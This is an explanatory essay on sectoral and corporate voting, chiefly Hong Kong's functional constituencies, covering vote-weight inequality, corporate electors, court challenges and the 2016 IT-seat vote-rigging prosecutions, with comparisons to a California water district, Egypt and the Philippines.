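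Later governments mostly adjusted the balance between sectors by changing the list of constituencies. Accountants and health workers other than doctors gained seats in 1988. Tourism, financial services, and real estate and construction followed in 1991. Patten's nine new constituencies in 1995 came closest to a systematic division, because they covered whole branches of the economy, such as manufacturing, or wholesale and retail. After the handover, the authorities replaced them with narrower ones.

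In Hong Kong today, finance, financial services and insurance each have a seat, and education has one. In 2021 commerce gained a third seat, while doctors and other health workers, who previously had separate seats, began to share one. This halved the health field's seats, although the number of nurses had not fallen. Such decisions have the same effect as giving commerce three votes and health one, though they can look technical because they appear in the law as the names of constituencies.

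In 2020 the Education constituency had 85,698 electors and the Finance constituency had 121. Each returned one member, so a Finance elector's vote carried about 708 times the weight of an Education elector's. To match Finance's number of seats per elector, Education would have needed about 708 seats, roughly ten times as many as the whole Legislative Council had. By 2025 both rolls had shrunk, and the ratio was about 666 to one.

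Defenders of this arrangement can compare it to federal senates. California and Wyoming each send two members to the US Senate, although California has nearly 70 times as many people, and most Americans accept that the Senate represents states. By the same reasoning, Hong Kong's functional seats represent sectors, regardless of how many people are in them. The comparison has some merit, but American states have their own governments and laws, and Congress cannot merge two of them on its own, whereas electoral law defines the sectors in the Legislative Council.

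Another defence is that finance produces far more of Hong Kong's income than education does, which a count of electors doesn't measure. That would be a reason to give finance one or more seats, but not to keep its tellers off the sector's electoral roll.

### Adding up one person's votes

Comparing two rolls still understates the inequality, because some people in Hong Kong vote in several constituencies. For *41 Privileged voters' power is 7,200 times a single-vote holder's* (2021), the Hong Kong news agency FactWire matched names, addresses and company details across the registers for that December's election. It found at least 41 people with four votes each and more than 650 with three. Each of the 41 had one vote in a geographical constituency, one in the Election Committee constituency, one as an individual in a functional constituency, and one on behalf of a corporate elector in another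 functional constituency.

FactWire calculated a person's influence as follows:

1. Take one constituency in which the person votes, and divide its seats by its number of votes. The technology and innovation constituency had one seat and 73 votes, so each vote was worth 0.0137 of a seat.
2. Divide the result by 90, the number of seats in the whole council. A technology and innovation vote was worth about 0.0152 per cent of the council.
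3. Do the same for the person's other votes, and add the results.

A person's influence is (1/90) × Σ(*s*/*v*), where *s* is the number of seats in a constituency, *v* is the number of votes in it, and the sum covers every constituency in which the person votes. If everyone votes, the influence of all the voters adds up to 100 per cent.

An ordinary resident had only a geographical vote. The 4,472,863 geographical voters filled 20 of the council's 90 seats, so the average geographical vote was worth 0.00000497 per cent of the council. The 41 people with four votes averaged 0.0358 per cent each, 7,215 times as much by FactWire's calculation. Together their votes were worth 1.47 per cent of the council, or about 1.3 seats.

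Most of this influence came from the Election Committee rather than functional constituencies. The committee's 1,448 members chose 40 of the 90 legislators, so each member's vote there was worth 40 ÷ 1,448 ÷ 90, or 0.0307 per cent, about six-sevenths of the average for the 41. Their functional votes contributed around 0.005 per cent, still roughly a thousand times the influence of an ordinary resident.

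A functional vote is worth more in a sector with fewer electors per seat. In Hong Kong in 2021, a teacher shared one functional seat with about 85,000 other electors, so her sector vote was worth about 2.6 times her geographical one. By the same calculation, a technology and innovation vote was worth about 3,000 geographical votes. Most people with a functional vote had only a modest advantage over their neighbours, and few had one that large.

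An IT manager at Bank of China (Hong Kong) topped FactWire's list, voting in the Election Committee, the technology and innovation constituency, the functional constituency for members of national bodies, and a geographical constituency. The rolls for the 2025 election give a rough update for anyone with the same four votes. The Election Committee had 1,466 voters, technology and innovation had about 70, and the national bodies constituency had 559. The geographical rolls had fallen to 4,138,992.

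| Vote | Share of the council, 2021 | Share of the council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Election Committee | 0.0307% | 0.0303% |
| Technology and innovation | 0.0152% | about 0.016% |
| National bodies | about 0.0017% | 0.0020% |
| Geographical (average) | 0.00000497% | 0.00000537% |
| All four votes | 0.0476% | about 0.048% |
| Multiple of one geographical vote | about 9,600 | about 9,000 |

The ratio fell slightly because fewer ordinary voters shared the 20 geographical seats, while the privileged votes were worth almost the same as before. To update the average for all 41 people, somebody would have to repeat the name matching with the 2025 registers.

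These percentages are average shares, not the chance that a vote decides a result. A vote in a constituency with one candidate cannot affect the result, however few voters are registered. FactWire also credited each corporate vote to the person who cast it, although a manager who votes for a bank may be following the bank's instructions. The method still allows a fair comparison of the rules. In 2016 an average geographical vote was worth 0.0000132 per cent of the council. Its value then fell by 62 per cent in a single reform, mainly because the number of geographical seats fell from 35 to 20 while the council grew.

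### Votes by the value of land

Hong Kong's unequal votes are a by-product of dividing seats between sectors of very different sizes. In California's Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District, the law deliberately gave some voters more votes than others, roughly in proportion to their financial stake. Only landowners could vote for the district's directors, and they had one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value. Landowners could be companies as well as people, and did not have to live in the district.

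The district covered 193,000 acres of farmland and had 77 residents, 18 of them children. Four companies farmed 85 per cent of the land and employed most of the residents. Some landowners, a landowner who also leased land, and some residents challenged the rules, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District*, in 1973. The challengers included the Salyer Land Company, one of the four companies that farmed most of the district.

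Since *Reynolds v. Sims* in 1964, the Court had required states to give people equal votes in elections for their legislatures, and it had later extended the rule to counties and some school bodies. The justices decided, by six votes to three, that the rule did not apply to the water district. William Rehnquist's majority opinion gave two main reasons. The district had a narrow purpose, storing and distributing water for farming, and ran no schools, police or hospitals. Its costs also fell on landowners, because it charged them for each project according to the benefit to their land and could place a claim on the land of anyone who did not pay. In the majority's view, California could reasonably have thought that owners would never agree to those charges without a dominant voice.

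Rehnquist accepted that the district's decisions might affect its residents, but he thought this was not enough to entitle them to vote. The cost of water also eventually affects people who buy food in distant cities, and nobody thinks they should elect the directors.

The largest landowner, the J. G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes. In an election to approve a canal project, three owners with less than four acres between them had one vote each. The three would pay $46 towards the project in total, or about $15 a vote, while Boswell would pay $817,685, or about $22 a vote.

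Projects also needed the approval of a majority of the voters, as well as a majority of the votes. About 190 owners made up a majority of the voters, and the 190 smallest held only 2.34 per cent of the land, so small owners who voted together could stop Boswell from imposing an expensive project on them. But this safeguard did not apply to the election of directors, and residents without land could not vote in either case.

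William Douglas, writing for the three dissenters, focused more on how the directors used their power. He wrote that Boswell had enough votes to control a majority of the board and that the district had held no election since 1947, although the law provided for one every two years. Boswell owned only about a third of the land, but landowners chose each director from a separate division of the district, which may explain Boswell's majority.

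A flood in 1969 covered 88,000 acres of the district. Some directors wanted to hold back river water in Buena Vista Lake, much as water managers had done to protect the basin in 1952, but the board voted six to four to set the proposal aside. Douglas explained the vote by pointing to Boswell's long lease on farmland in the Buena Vista basin, where flooding would have interfered with the next season's crops. At the flood's height, the water was more than 15 feet above the home of Ellison, a resident and one of the people who sued. He had no vote because he owned no farmland.

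The formula measured one kind of stake reasonably well, because owners with more valuable land usually had more to gain from irrigation and would pay more for it. But the law left buildings out of the assessed value, so houses that a flood might destroy added no votes. The formula also ignored what an owner had to gain or lose outside the district. Weighting votes by stake relies on the people with the most votes wanting the organisation to succeed. If Douglas was right about the lease, the district's most powerful voter had a good reason to let part of the district flood.

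Douglas's account is limited because the parties submitted the case on written statements, without witnesses, so nobody questioned the directors about their motives. The majority did not discuss the vote in its opinion, and Douglas did not estimate what diverting the water would have cost or how much damage it would have prevented. Boswell also owned a great deal of land in the flooded basin, and it may have had more ordinary reasons to vote as it did.

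A defender of the rule could also argue that equal votes would have been worse. Fewer than 60 adults lived in the district, most of them employees of the big landowners, and they could have approved projects worth millions of dollars and left other people to pay. The large owners might then have competed for votes by housing more employees. Rehnquist pointed out that tenants who wanted a say could bargain for their landlord's vote as part of the lease, but a tenant who badly needs land is in a weak position to ask for it.

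This is a good argument for letting landowners decide whether to build a canal, but a much weaker one for letting them decide about floods, in which people without land may lose their homes. The majority treated flood control as incidental to the district's work. Douglas answered that in this part of California, storing water and controlling floods were parts of the same job. The state could have let landowners vote on irrigation and all residents vote on floods, but the proposal to use Buena Vista Lake concerned both, so someone would have had to decide which group would vote on it.

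## Deciding whether companies or people vote

The electoral roll for a sector's seat can list everyone who works in the sector, the professionals licensed to practise in it, the firms that operate in it, or the associations that represent it. Hong Kong has used all four kinds of roll, and has sometimes switched a seat from one kind to another.

### Four kinds of roll

Suppose a city wants one legislator to represent its bus industry. If every worker can vote, the drivers, mechanics and ticket clerks will easily outnumber the owners. Of the four options, giving every worker a vote is the closest to what Cole wanted for his guilds. Its main drawback is the difficulty of working out who qualifies, because nobody keeps an official list of bus workers, people change jobs, and officials would have to decide whether the cook in the depot canteen counts.

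Licensed professionals are easier to list because a regulator already keeps a register of them. Hong Kong takes most of its individual electors from such registers. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *The Functional Constituencies and their Electors* lists 15 groups who can vote for the medical seat, including doctors, nurses and practitioners of Chinese medicine. Dietitians and speech therapists qualify only if they work for the government or in certain hospitals, clinics and publicly funded services, and hospital porters have no vote. Most jobs do not need a licence, so this method cannot cover a whole economy.

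The argument for giving firms the vote is that a firm pays taxes and bears the loss when a law damages its business, while its employees already have a vote where they live. Firms are also easy to list if they need a licence, as banks and insurers do. The objection is that the owners then speak for the employees, who may want something different.

Giving votes to associations suits trades with many small operators, such as taxis. Association officers follow policy closely, and governments already consult them. But one person can belong to several associations, and members may never find out how their officers voted. In Hong Kong's labour constituency, a trade union with 50,000 members has one vote, the same as a union with 50.

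### Who was on the Transport roll

Hong Kong's Transport constituency mixes firms and associations. For Webb-site's *Corporate Voting in HK Elections* (2005), David Webb, an investor who campaigned for shareholders' rights, searched company reports and his own database to find out who owned the 191 eligible electors on the government's list. Only 182 had registered for the 2004 election. Webb could not say which ones had voted, because the law let people inspect the register but restricted how they could use it.

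He counted 36 taxi associations, 19 minibus associations and 10 associations of driving instructors, which together made up 65 of the 191 electors, or just over a third. Only seven of the 36 taxi associations had "drivers" in their names, while most of the others referred to owners, merchants, operators or radio-call services. Names are a poor guide to membership, but the difference between owners and drivers matters because many drivers rent their taxis from owners, so a higher rent would help owners and hurt drivers.

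Webb also found that the brothers Walter, Thomas and Raymond Kwok, who controlled the property developer Sun Hung Kai Properties, had stakes in 11 electors. These included bus companies, a car park operator, a toll road and a driving school. Having a stake in a company does not always mean controlling its vote, and Webb's figures give a rough idea of how much the family controlled:

- The developer owned more than half of three of the electors.
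- Three more belonged mostly or entirely to a bus group in which the developer held 33 per cent, which may have been enough to direct their votes.
- The developer owned exactly half of three others.
- It owned less than half of the last two. Another businessman's company held 70 per cent of the driving school.

The family therefore probably controlled three to six votes and may have influenced a few more. Even 11 votes would have been only six per cent of the 182 registered, far too few to win the seat alone. If every elector had voted, 92 votes would have guaranteed victory. The 65 small-operator associations seem more important than the family.

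The Hong Kong government wholly or mainly owned three electors: the airport authority and two railway companies. Through them, it could vote in an election for the legislature that was supposed to scrutinise it. Companies owned by the governments of Dubai and Singapore jointly owned another elector, a container terminal business.

Webb opposed corporate voting. He published the study a few days before a pro-democracy march and told his readers that corporate voting was reason enough to join it. He also studied only one sector, which he chose himself. But he printed the names behind his main counts, so anyone could check them, whatever his politics.

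Webb's evidence that the sector benefited from its votes is weaker. He pointed out that taxi and minibus owners had received HK$1.4 billion in public grants to buy vehicles that ran on liquefied petroleum gas. But the grants also benefited the public through cleaner air, and he did not show that the Transport seat played any role in securing them.

### Two companies, two votes

The number of registered Transport electors rose from 137 in 1998 to 152 in 2000 and 182 in 2004, an increase of a third in six years. Webb doubted that the number of people in the industry had grown that much. He thought the rule of one vote for each body had encouraged people to create new bodies, or to keep existing ones separate.

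Suppose ten bus companies have one vote each, and one of them moves its depots and its ticket sales into two new companies. Its owner now has three votes out of 12, raising her share from 10 to 25 per cent, although she runs the same buses with the same staff. If two of the other companies merge, they lose a vote.

An owner would gain nothing by splitting her company if votes were in proportion to the number of employees, because each part would get only its share of the votes. An intermediate rule would give a company votes in proportion to the square root of its workforce. A company of 400 would then have 20 votes, but two companies of 200 would have about 14 each, or 28 in all. Any rule that gives smaller companies more votes per employee lets owners gain votes by splitting. Treating all companies under one owner as a single elector would prevent this, but someone would then have to investigate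 who owns each company.

The growth of the roll does not prove that people were gaming it, because the law names each Transport elector and an owner cannot simply set up a company and register it. The government has to propose adding the name, and legislators have to agree. This makes it harder for an owner to gain extra votes, but it also lets the government choose who gets a vote.

By 2025 the law named 228 bodies in the Transport constituency, of which 217 had registered. Seventeen of the 228 have names that include China Merchants, COSCO or Chu Kong, three state-owned mainland Chinese groups. The Chu Kong group has seven entries, including a shipyard, a warehouse business and a shipping agency. These may all be real businesses that the group would run separately anyway, but a rival that kept the same activities in one company would have one vote.

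The extra votes can be an unintended result of how a company organises itself. The South China Morning Post's *A firm grip on elections* describes a report on the 1998 election by the campaign group Hong Kong Human Rights Monitor. The report found that the property developer Robert Ng cast or controlled about 40 votes. At least 17 voting companies had their registered address at the headquarters of his firm, Sino Land, and each could vote once for the real estate and construction seat and once in the poll for the Election Committee. Developers often put each building in its own company for tax or administrative reasons, so Ng could have controlled these votes without creating any companies for the election and without anyone registering falsely.

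### Patten's wide rolls

Chris Patten's reforms, which took effect in 1995, tried to solve these problems by giving the vote only to people. The British and Hong Kong governments argued that corporate voting could let one person control several votes, and that very small electorates created a risk of corruption. Hong Kong had recently had a case of such corruption.

In the older business constituencies, the vote passed from companies to their directors. A table in a British government file, *Electorate of the 21 Existing functional Constituencies* (1993), estimates how many people this would include, assuming about six directors per company. The last column gives the number of registered bodies in 2025.

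| Constituency | Registered electors, 1993 | Eligible individuals under Patten's plan | Registered bodies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (First) | 1,440 | 15,600 | 933 |
| Commercial (Second) | 2,315, including some individuals | 23,100 | 393 |
| Industrial (First) | 441 | 5,400 | 365 |
| Industrial (Second) | 1,239 | 13,800 | 520 |

Giving directors the vote stops one person from voting through several companies in the same constituency. But staff still cannot vote, and an owner who wants to control more votes could appoint more directors instead of forming more companies.

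The nine new constituencies went much further, giving a vote to anyone who worked in their sectors. The one for finance, insurance, property and business services had 171,534 registered electors. Six candidates stood in 1995, four for political parties. Andrew Cheng of the Democratic Party won with 25,658 votes, or 39.7 per cent. The candidate of the DAB, the main pro-Beijing party, came second with 18,674. The Liberal Party, which was close to business, got only 5,771. Turnout was 40 per cent.

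Beijing rejected Patten's changes and did not let the members elected in 1995 stay on after the handover. Webb-site attributes this to the wider voter rolls. When corporate voting returned in 1998, the closest successor to Cheng's seat was the Insurance seat, elected by fewer than 200 insurance companies. Bernard Chan, an executive of his family's insurance company, won it.

Insurance is an imperfect successor, since banks, stockbrokers and property developers had separate seats in 1998. But a bank clerk who could vote for Cheng in 1995 had no functional vote in 1998, because the finance constituency's electors were banks and similar companies, not their staff. Young's *Judicial Review of Elections in Hong Kong* (2016) gives the total functional electorate in 1998 as 127,075 individuals and 11,909 bodies.

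Supporters of corporate voting could argue that the 1995 contest was no longer functional. Most of the candidates had party labels, the Democratic Party was also popular in the geographical constituencies, and a clerk who voted for it may have had Beijing in mind rather than insurance premiums. On this view, a roll of 171,534 people just gives some residents a second vote in a general election. That is a fair criticism of very broad sectors, but a less convincing reason to give the clerk's vote to her employer, who may also have had Beijing in mind.

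The results do not isolate the effect of the roll, because the sector's boundaries changed at the same time. The professions provide some further evidence. Webb observed in 2005 that constituencies with thousands of individual electors, such as law, medicine and accountancy, tended to elect pro-democracy members, while the government relied on the corporate constituencies to balance them.

### The court case

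In 2009 a Hong Kong court heard a challenge to corporate voting from a taxi driver and a renovation worker, neither of whom could vote in a functional constituency. Dozens of taxi associations were on the Transport roll, but the votes belonged to the associations, not to individual drivers.

According to Young, the applicants relied on two guarantees. Article 26 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, gives permanent residents the right to vote. Article 21 of the Bill of Rights gives every permanent resident a vote by "universal and equal suffrage". The applicants argued that only human beings can be permanent residents, so the law could not give votes to companies. They also argued that corporate voting discriminated against people who could not afford to set up companies.

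The judge, Andrew Cheung, ruled against the challengers. He found that the drafters of the Basic Law intended corporate voting to continue after 1997, and concluded that the rights they relied on did not apply to functional elections. The Court of Appeal reached the same result. One of its judges, Frank Stock, suggested the narrower reason that Article 26 guarantees residents a vote but does not stop the government from giving votes to others. In January 2012 the Court of Final Appeal refused to hear the case, noting that the annexes to the Basic Law mention corporate bodies.

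Stock's reading of the text is persuasive, since a rule that every resident may use the library does not prevent the library from admitting visitors. But an extra vote dilutes the existing ones, whereas an extra visitor does not make the residents' library cards worth less. The discrimination argument comes closer to that problem, and Young regrets that the judges did not take it more seriously. They faulted the remedy the applicants requested and their standing to complain, since neither applicant was a functional voter. The lack of a functional vote is an awkward ground for dismissing the complaint, because people without one have the most reason to object.

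Earlier in 2009 the same judge had struck down a blanket ban on voting by prisoners. Young sees a pattern of Hong Kong's courts protecting voting rights firmly until a case touches matters that Beijing cares about. He may be right, but the rulings also have a more ordinary explanation. The Basic Law expressly includes functional constituencies in the legislature and does not ban prisoners from voting.

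Patten's voter rolls had also survived a court challenge. In 1994, two residents without a functional vote complained that some people had two votes and that the constituencies were very unequal in size. The courts held that the colonial constitution expressly permitted the extra votes and that functional constituencies naturally vary in size. That left politicians to decide whether companies or workers would vote.

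A company's representative had to be a permanent resident, but the company or organisation itself did not need any ties to Hong Kong. Foreign consulates could therefore qualify to vote through membership of a chamber of commerce, until legislators amended the law in 2011 and 2012 to stop them.

### The rolls since 2021

Beijing's 2021 reform abolished the District Council (Second) constituency, which had given a functional vote to every voter who did not have one in another functional constituency. In 2025 only about 4.5 per cent of voters registered in geographical constituencies also had an individual functional vote.

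The reform also replaced people with organisations in the information technology constituency. In 2016 the constituency had roughly 12,000 electors, most of them individual members of professional bodies. It is now called technology and innovation, and in 2025 it had 71 electors, all organisations. The Hong Kong Computer Society has one vote, however many members it has.

As on the Transport roll, an organisation can get more votes under the new list if its parts are listed separately. The list names 16 state key laboratories, which are nationally recognised research units, and each can register separately. Five belong to the University of Hong Kong and one to Hong Kong Baptist University. A research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is listed along with two of its own centres. A university's number of votes therefore depends on how its research is organised, although the laboratories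 were not set up to win votes.

In 2016 Young described constituencies in which both companies and individuals voted. By 2025 the Electoral Affairs Commission recorded only organisations or only individuals as voters in each of the 28 constituencies. In catering, for example, a company can vote if it holds a food licence and belongs to one of three trade associations, but a woman who holds the licence for her noodle shop in her own name cannot.

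Practitioners of Chinese medicine, however, joined the medical roll, according to a 2021 paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, and teachers kept their individual votes for the education seat, which had 74,987 electors in 2025. But teachers lost their votes in the education section of the Election Committee, which also chooses the chief executive. The Standard's *Fewer voters to elect election committee members amid electoral changes* reports that the section's electorate fell from more than 100,000 to about 1,700 when schools and other institutions replaced individual teachers as voters. Ivan Choy, a political scientist, told the newspaper that the winners might not represent mainstream opinion in education.

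Companies have voted much more reliably than individuals. In 2021, turnout was 98.96 per cent in the new commercial constituency for mainland enterprises and 18.27 per cent among social workers, according to The Standard's *Highs and lows mark functional constituencies races*. In 2025, every elector in the mainland enterprises' constituency had voted by 12.30 p.m. (China Daily, 2025). Voting is part of a company representative's job, whereas social workers have to give up part of their Sunday, and since 2021 officials have vetted the candidates they can choose from.

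### Balanced participation

The Hong Kong government's main defence of functional constituencies is that they provide "balanced participation". The phrase became important in April 2004, when the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decided that any change to Hong Kong's elections must help all sectors and groups take part in a balanced way. The Hong Kong government also says that members chosen by corporate electors help sustain the capitalist system. Before the 2012 election, it asked the public to agree that it should not replace corporate votes with votes for directors or other individuals. Big Lychee, a satirical blog, rephrased this as asking whether "non-humans" should go on voting.

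A reasonable argument for functional constituencies is that an election with one vote per resident gives little weight to an industry with few workers, however much the city depends on it. A reserved seat ensures that someone in the legislature understands the industry and can defend it.

The 2025 rolls look unbalanced by any simple measure. In the business constituencies, 6,955 bodies elect 15 of the 30 functional members, while 184,562 people in the seven professional constituencies elect seven. Trade unions elect three, and the other five represent farming and fishing, culture, technology, rural leaders and members of national bodies. Business's share of the economy might justify half the seats, but the government would have to explain how it measured that share.

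Balance between sectors also does not explain why a bus company or a bank can vote in its sector but its mechanics or tellers cannot.

Webb-site offers a less flattering explanation, that the government has more influence over companies than over the public because companies' profits often depend on government licences, land leases, taxes and subsidies. If Webb is right, the members whom companies elect should usually support the government, and Young says that they do. But they may do so because company directors agree with a government that keeps taxes low. Comparing these members' votes on bills that the government wanted and their own industries disliked would help test Webb's explanation.

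The technology seat is a more direct test of the official defence. The sector had one member before 2021 and has one now, so replacing thousands of individual electors with a few dozen organisations changed only who could speak for the sector, not the balance between sectors.

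## Keeping false members off the roll

Officials need little more than a person's age, residence status and address to put them on a geographical roll. A functional roll also depends on what people do for a living, which governments rarely record, so officials rely on others to tell them who belongs. In Hong Kong they have relied on voters' own declarations, professional bodies and company records.

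Voters' own declarations mattered most in Chris Patten's nine broad constituencies of 1995. The Hong Kong Government classified workers by their employer's main line of business, so a receptionist at a bus company counted as a transport worker. About 2.7 million people were eligible. In the Hong Kong Government's *Accuracy of electoral roll*, a legislator warned that officials could check these declarations only selectively.

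Lying would have gained a voter very little, though, because nearly every worker qualified for one of the new constituencies, and a false declaration could only move a vote from one huge roll to another. When a roll excludes most people, a false declaration gives someone a vote they would not otherwise have.

By 2016 the information technology constituency was exclusive in this way, and it relied mostly on professional bodies. The law named the bodies whose members could vote. CMAB's *Eligibility of electors of the Information Technology Functional Constituency*, a written answer from the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau, describes the procedure:

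1. Each body admitted members under its own constitution. It needed the bureau's approval to change its membership criteria.
2. Every year the body sent the Registration and Electoral Office a list of members who met the legal requirements.
3. When someone applied to register, the office checked whether their name was on the list.

The government therefore controlled the wording of the membership rules, but each body decided whether an applicant satisfied them. Officials knew this was a weak point. The electoral office had written to the bodies every year since 2012 to urge them to manage their membership properly, and anti-corruption officers had visited them since 2013 to give advice.

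Charles Mok, who held the information technology seat, had asked the bureau about reports that a listed body was converting the members of an unlisted body into its own, which would give them the vote. The bureau replied on 27 April 2016 that it kept no figures on such arrangements or on complaints about them. By then, a group of taxi drivers' representatives had already spent two weeks enrolling false members to help unseat Mok.

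### The taxi association and the engineers' institute

In April 2016 Li Wai-man, the corporate affairs director of the Taxi Drivers and Operators Association, asked its vice-secretary to find a way for members to vote in a functional constituency. Individual drivers had no vote in the Transport constituency. The vice-secretary learned that he could register for the information technology seat by joining the Hong Kong section of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body.

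The Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) investigated the case. According to its *One more from taxi association admits role in ITFC vote buying* (2021), Li then sent the association's clerk a blank voter registration form on 7 April. Between 12 April and 1 May she enrolled people in the institute as full members, using false information about their qualifications, education or experience. The vice-secretary lent his credit cards to pay the fees of about US$32,000 (HK$250,000), and Li repaid him, mostly in cash through ATMs.

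In mid-April, a member of the association's executive committee used a family chat group to offer his three sisters HK$1,000 each to join an "IT Club", register as voters and vote as instructed. One sister passed the offer to her relatives, and the committee member's son passed it to his schoolmates. Together they found 36 people, including themselves. None of the 36 worked in information technology or had a relevant qualification, according to ICAC's *Four admit bribes-for-votes in IT Functional Constituency at 2016 LegCo Election* (2021). The son kept part of the money, paying three friends HK$850 each and a fourth HK$700.

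Between 30 April and 2 May the electoral office received 124 registration forms with "Engineers" misspelled as "Enginess" in the institute's name. It put 118 of the applicants on the final roll.

Before the September election, Li sent messages urging people to vote for Eric Yeung, a technology executive and Mok's only opponent. The Star's *Former Hong Kong taxi group director, 10 others jailed* (2021) reports that Li also described the right choice as "the one who is not Charles Mok". That instruction makes the scheme hard to defend as a protest, even if one sympathises with taxi drivers who wanted a functional vote of their own. Yeung lost, and ICAC did not charge him.

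By April 2017 ICAC had arrested 72 people, and in September 2019 it charged 17. A judge jailed eleven of them in October 2021 for between six weeks and 12 months (ICAC's *Eleven jailed for bribery and vote-rigging in ITFC of 2016 LegCo Election* (2021)). By then the constituency no longer existed. In March 2021, in a linked case, a magistrate had jailed three others, including a father and daughter who had signed up their family and her boyfriend (ICAC's *Trio jailed for bribery in IT Functional Constituency at 2016 LegCo Election* (2021)). ICAC's *Six in 2016 LegCo Election bribery and vote-rigging case have sentences increased* (2022) reports that the Court of Appeal thought six of the eleven sentences were too light and raised them to between 10 and 23 months.

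The day after the 2019 charges, David Webb of Webb-site pointed out in *A curious addition to the Transport Constituency* that a government bill before the Legislative Council would add the same taxi association to the Transport roll. The association's officers had been accused of getting onto another sector's roll fraudulently.

ICAC's press releases from 31 May and 1 June 2021 put the number of people the organisers enrolled at about 240, while those from September onwards put it at about 127. ICAC did not explain the change. ICAC's *Four guilty of bribes-for-votes in IT Functional Constituency at 2016 LegCo Election* (2021) gives the lower number but refers to fees for "several hundred persons". Prosecutors may have cut the count to the people whose false details they could prove, without changing the total for fees. The number who reached the final roll is 118 throughout.

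### The price of a false vote

The organisers wasted much of their money, because many of the memberships never produced a vote. The table shows the HK$250,000 in fees divided by the number of people left at each stage.

| Stage | People | Fees per person |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, by ICAC's earlier figure | about 240 | HK$1,040 |
| Enrolled, by ICAC's later figure | about 127 | HK$1,970 |
| On the final roll | 118 | HK$2,120 |
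| Took a ballot paper (estimate) | about 72 | HK$3,500 |

The last row is an estimate based on the committee member's group. Of the 36 people in it, 31 reached the final roll and 19 of those took ballot papers, a turnout of 61 per cent. If the rest of the 118 voted at the same rate, about 72 of them took ballot papers. Paying each of the 118 a HK$1,000 reward would have raised the cost to about HK$5,100 per ballot paper. The organisers still could not have known how anyone voted, because the ballot was secret.

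The constituency had 12,115 electors (Electoral Affairs Commission, *Breakdown of No. of Electors*), so the 118 made up just under 1 per cent of the roll. Mok beat Yeung by 6,253 votes to 3,425 (Hong Kong Government, *LegCo General Election results*, 2016), a margin of 2,828, or about 24 times the number of false electors. Overturning that result would have cost the organisers about HK$6 million in fees alone, and every recruit would have had to vote.

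The two candidates' combined votes came to about 80 per cent of the roll, so the recruits in the committee member's group were less likely to vote than genuine electors, although they had promised to vote in return for money.

Fraud on this scale could decide a close election. In 2008 Mok lost the same seat by 2,017 votes to 1,982, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Legco election results* (2008). That margin of 35 votes is less than a third of 118 and about half of the estimated 72. A similar group of false electors on Mok's side could have reversed the result for well under the HK$250,000 that the taxi association's officers spent in 2016.

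The roll had 5,650 electors in 2015 and more than doubled in a year. The 118 known false members account for less than 2 per cent of that growth. Mok's winning vote in 2016 was larger than the entire 2015 roll. Most of the newcomers may well have been genuine, since Mok later put the number of people working in the industry at about 100,000. But the checks that let in 118 taxi drivers, relatives and students would have let in other groups too.

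### Dormant companies and other odd electors

The information technology roll also included 404 companies and other bodies. In *Concerns about Hong Kong's functional constituencies and vote-rigging* (South China Morning Post, 2016), Joyce Ng found four inactive firms among them, all linked to Joe Lok Wing-kay, a council member of an internet professionals' association that pro-establishment figures had helped to found. A fashion business occupied the address of two of the firms. The election authorities confirmed that dormant companies could vote. Lok said he was happy about this and might use his right to vote, since his companies had paid tax and employed people in the past. He also pointed out that "a dormant company can be made active again".

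Lam and Ng, in *Dubious voters for Hong Kong’s Legislative Council functional constituencies revealed* (2016), found two pro-Beijing youth groups on the wholesale and retail roll and a property management agent on the information technology roll.

Some electors were in the wrong constituency without having sought an advantage. The Hong Kong Printers Association had a vote in the Insurance constituency, and a legislator told a committee in 2019 that it had been asking for 20 years to move to the constituency for culture and publishing (Legislative Council's *Minutes of meeting* (2019)). Officials replied that the law put the association with the insurers because it was an approved association of underwriters.

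These electors had obeyed the rules, while the taxi association's recruits had broken them. The simplest way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the elector would still qualify if everybody told the truth. A taxi driver who had described his real job to the engineers' institute should not have become a full member. Lok's companies stayed on the roll after he discussed them with a newspaper.

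Prosecutors can deal with the taxi drivers, but dealing with the dormant firms requires legislation. Membership conversion, which Mok had asked about, could be within the rules or against them. If the members who convert meet the listed body's usual standards, nobody has cheated, even if the purpose is to gain votes. An owner who holds a business through several companies and collects a vote for each is also within the rules.

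Hong Kong's checks for defunct companies are fairly light. Before each general election, the government asks its departments whether they know of any listed bodies that have closed or become inactive. The electoral office then writes to each of these bodies and removes it from the roll if it does not send a valid reply. An owner who wants to keep a dormant company's vote has a strong incentive to reply. When a legislator asked whether this process would catch a company that had stopped operating but remained officially registered, the deputy secretary said that departments would be invited to report any they knew of.

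According to official figures, the 2016 functional rolls contained 15,752 corporate electors, of which 14,444 had appointed someone to vote for them. The other 1,308, about 8 per cent, could not vote, which gives a rough idea of how many had lost interest. Some may have been dormant, and others may have been active but not interested in voting.

### Egypt's workers and farmers

Egypt reserved seats for candidates from certain occupations, but everybody could vote. Gamal Abdel Nasser's constitution of 1964 required workers and farmers to hold at least half the seats in parliament, and the 1971 constitution kept the rule. In most elections each constituency elected two members, at least one of whom had to be a worker or a farmer.

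Election law defined both categories. A farmer had to live in the countryside, have farming as his sole occupation and main livelihood, and, together with his wife and young children, hold no more than ten feddans (about ten acres). A worker had to live mainly on earnings from manual or mental work and belong to a trade union. The law excluded most university graduates.

Retired army and police officers and wealthy businessmen stood for these seats anyway, and the newspapers and courts spent years arguing about who was really a farmer. Some of these candidates probably lied, but a retired police general with a few acres might have been right to say that farming was now his only occupation. The definition was based on his present circumstances, although the quota was meant to bring in people who had spent their lives in the fields. Voters could have rejected him, but they often wanted a well-connected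 member who could get them things like a road or a clinic.

The 2012 constitution kept the quota for the next parliament but changed the definitions. It defined a farmer as anyone who had farmed for at least ten years, which would have disqualified many of the retired officers. It defined a worker as anyone employed by somebody else for pay, which would have included the chief executive of a bank. The army suspended the constitution in July 2013, before Egypt had elected a parliament under it, and the 2014 constitution abolished the guarantee of half the seats.

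### The Philippine party list

The 1987 Philippine constitution reserves a fifth of the House of Representatives for members elected through party lists. Each voter chooses a district representative and one party-list group from anywhere in the country on the same ballot. A 1995 law named the sectors these groups could represent, including labour, peasants, fisherfolk, the urban poor, indigenous communities, women, young people and overseas workers.

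Every citizen can vote for any group, so nobody has to fake a membership to get a ballot paper. Groups can still game the system by adopting the name of a poor sector and nominating a rich politician.

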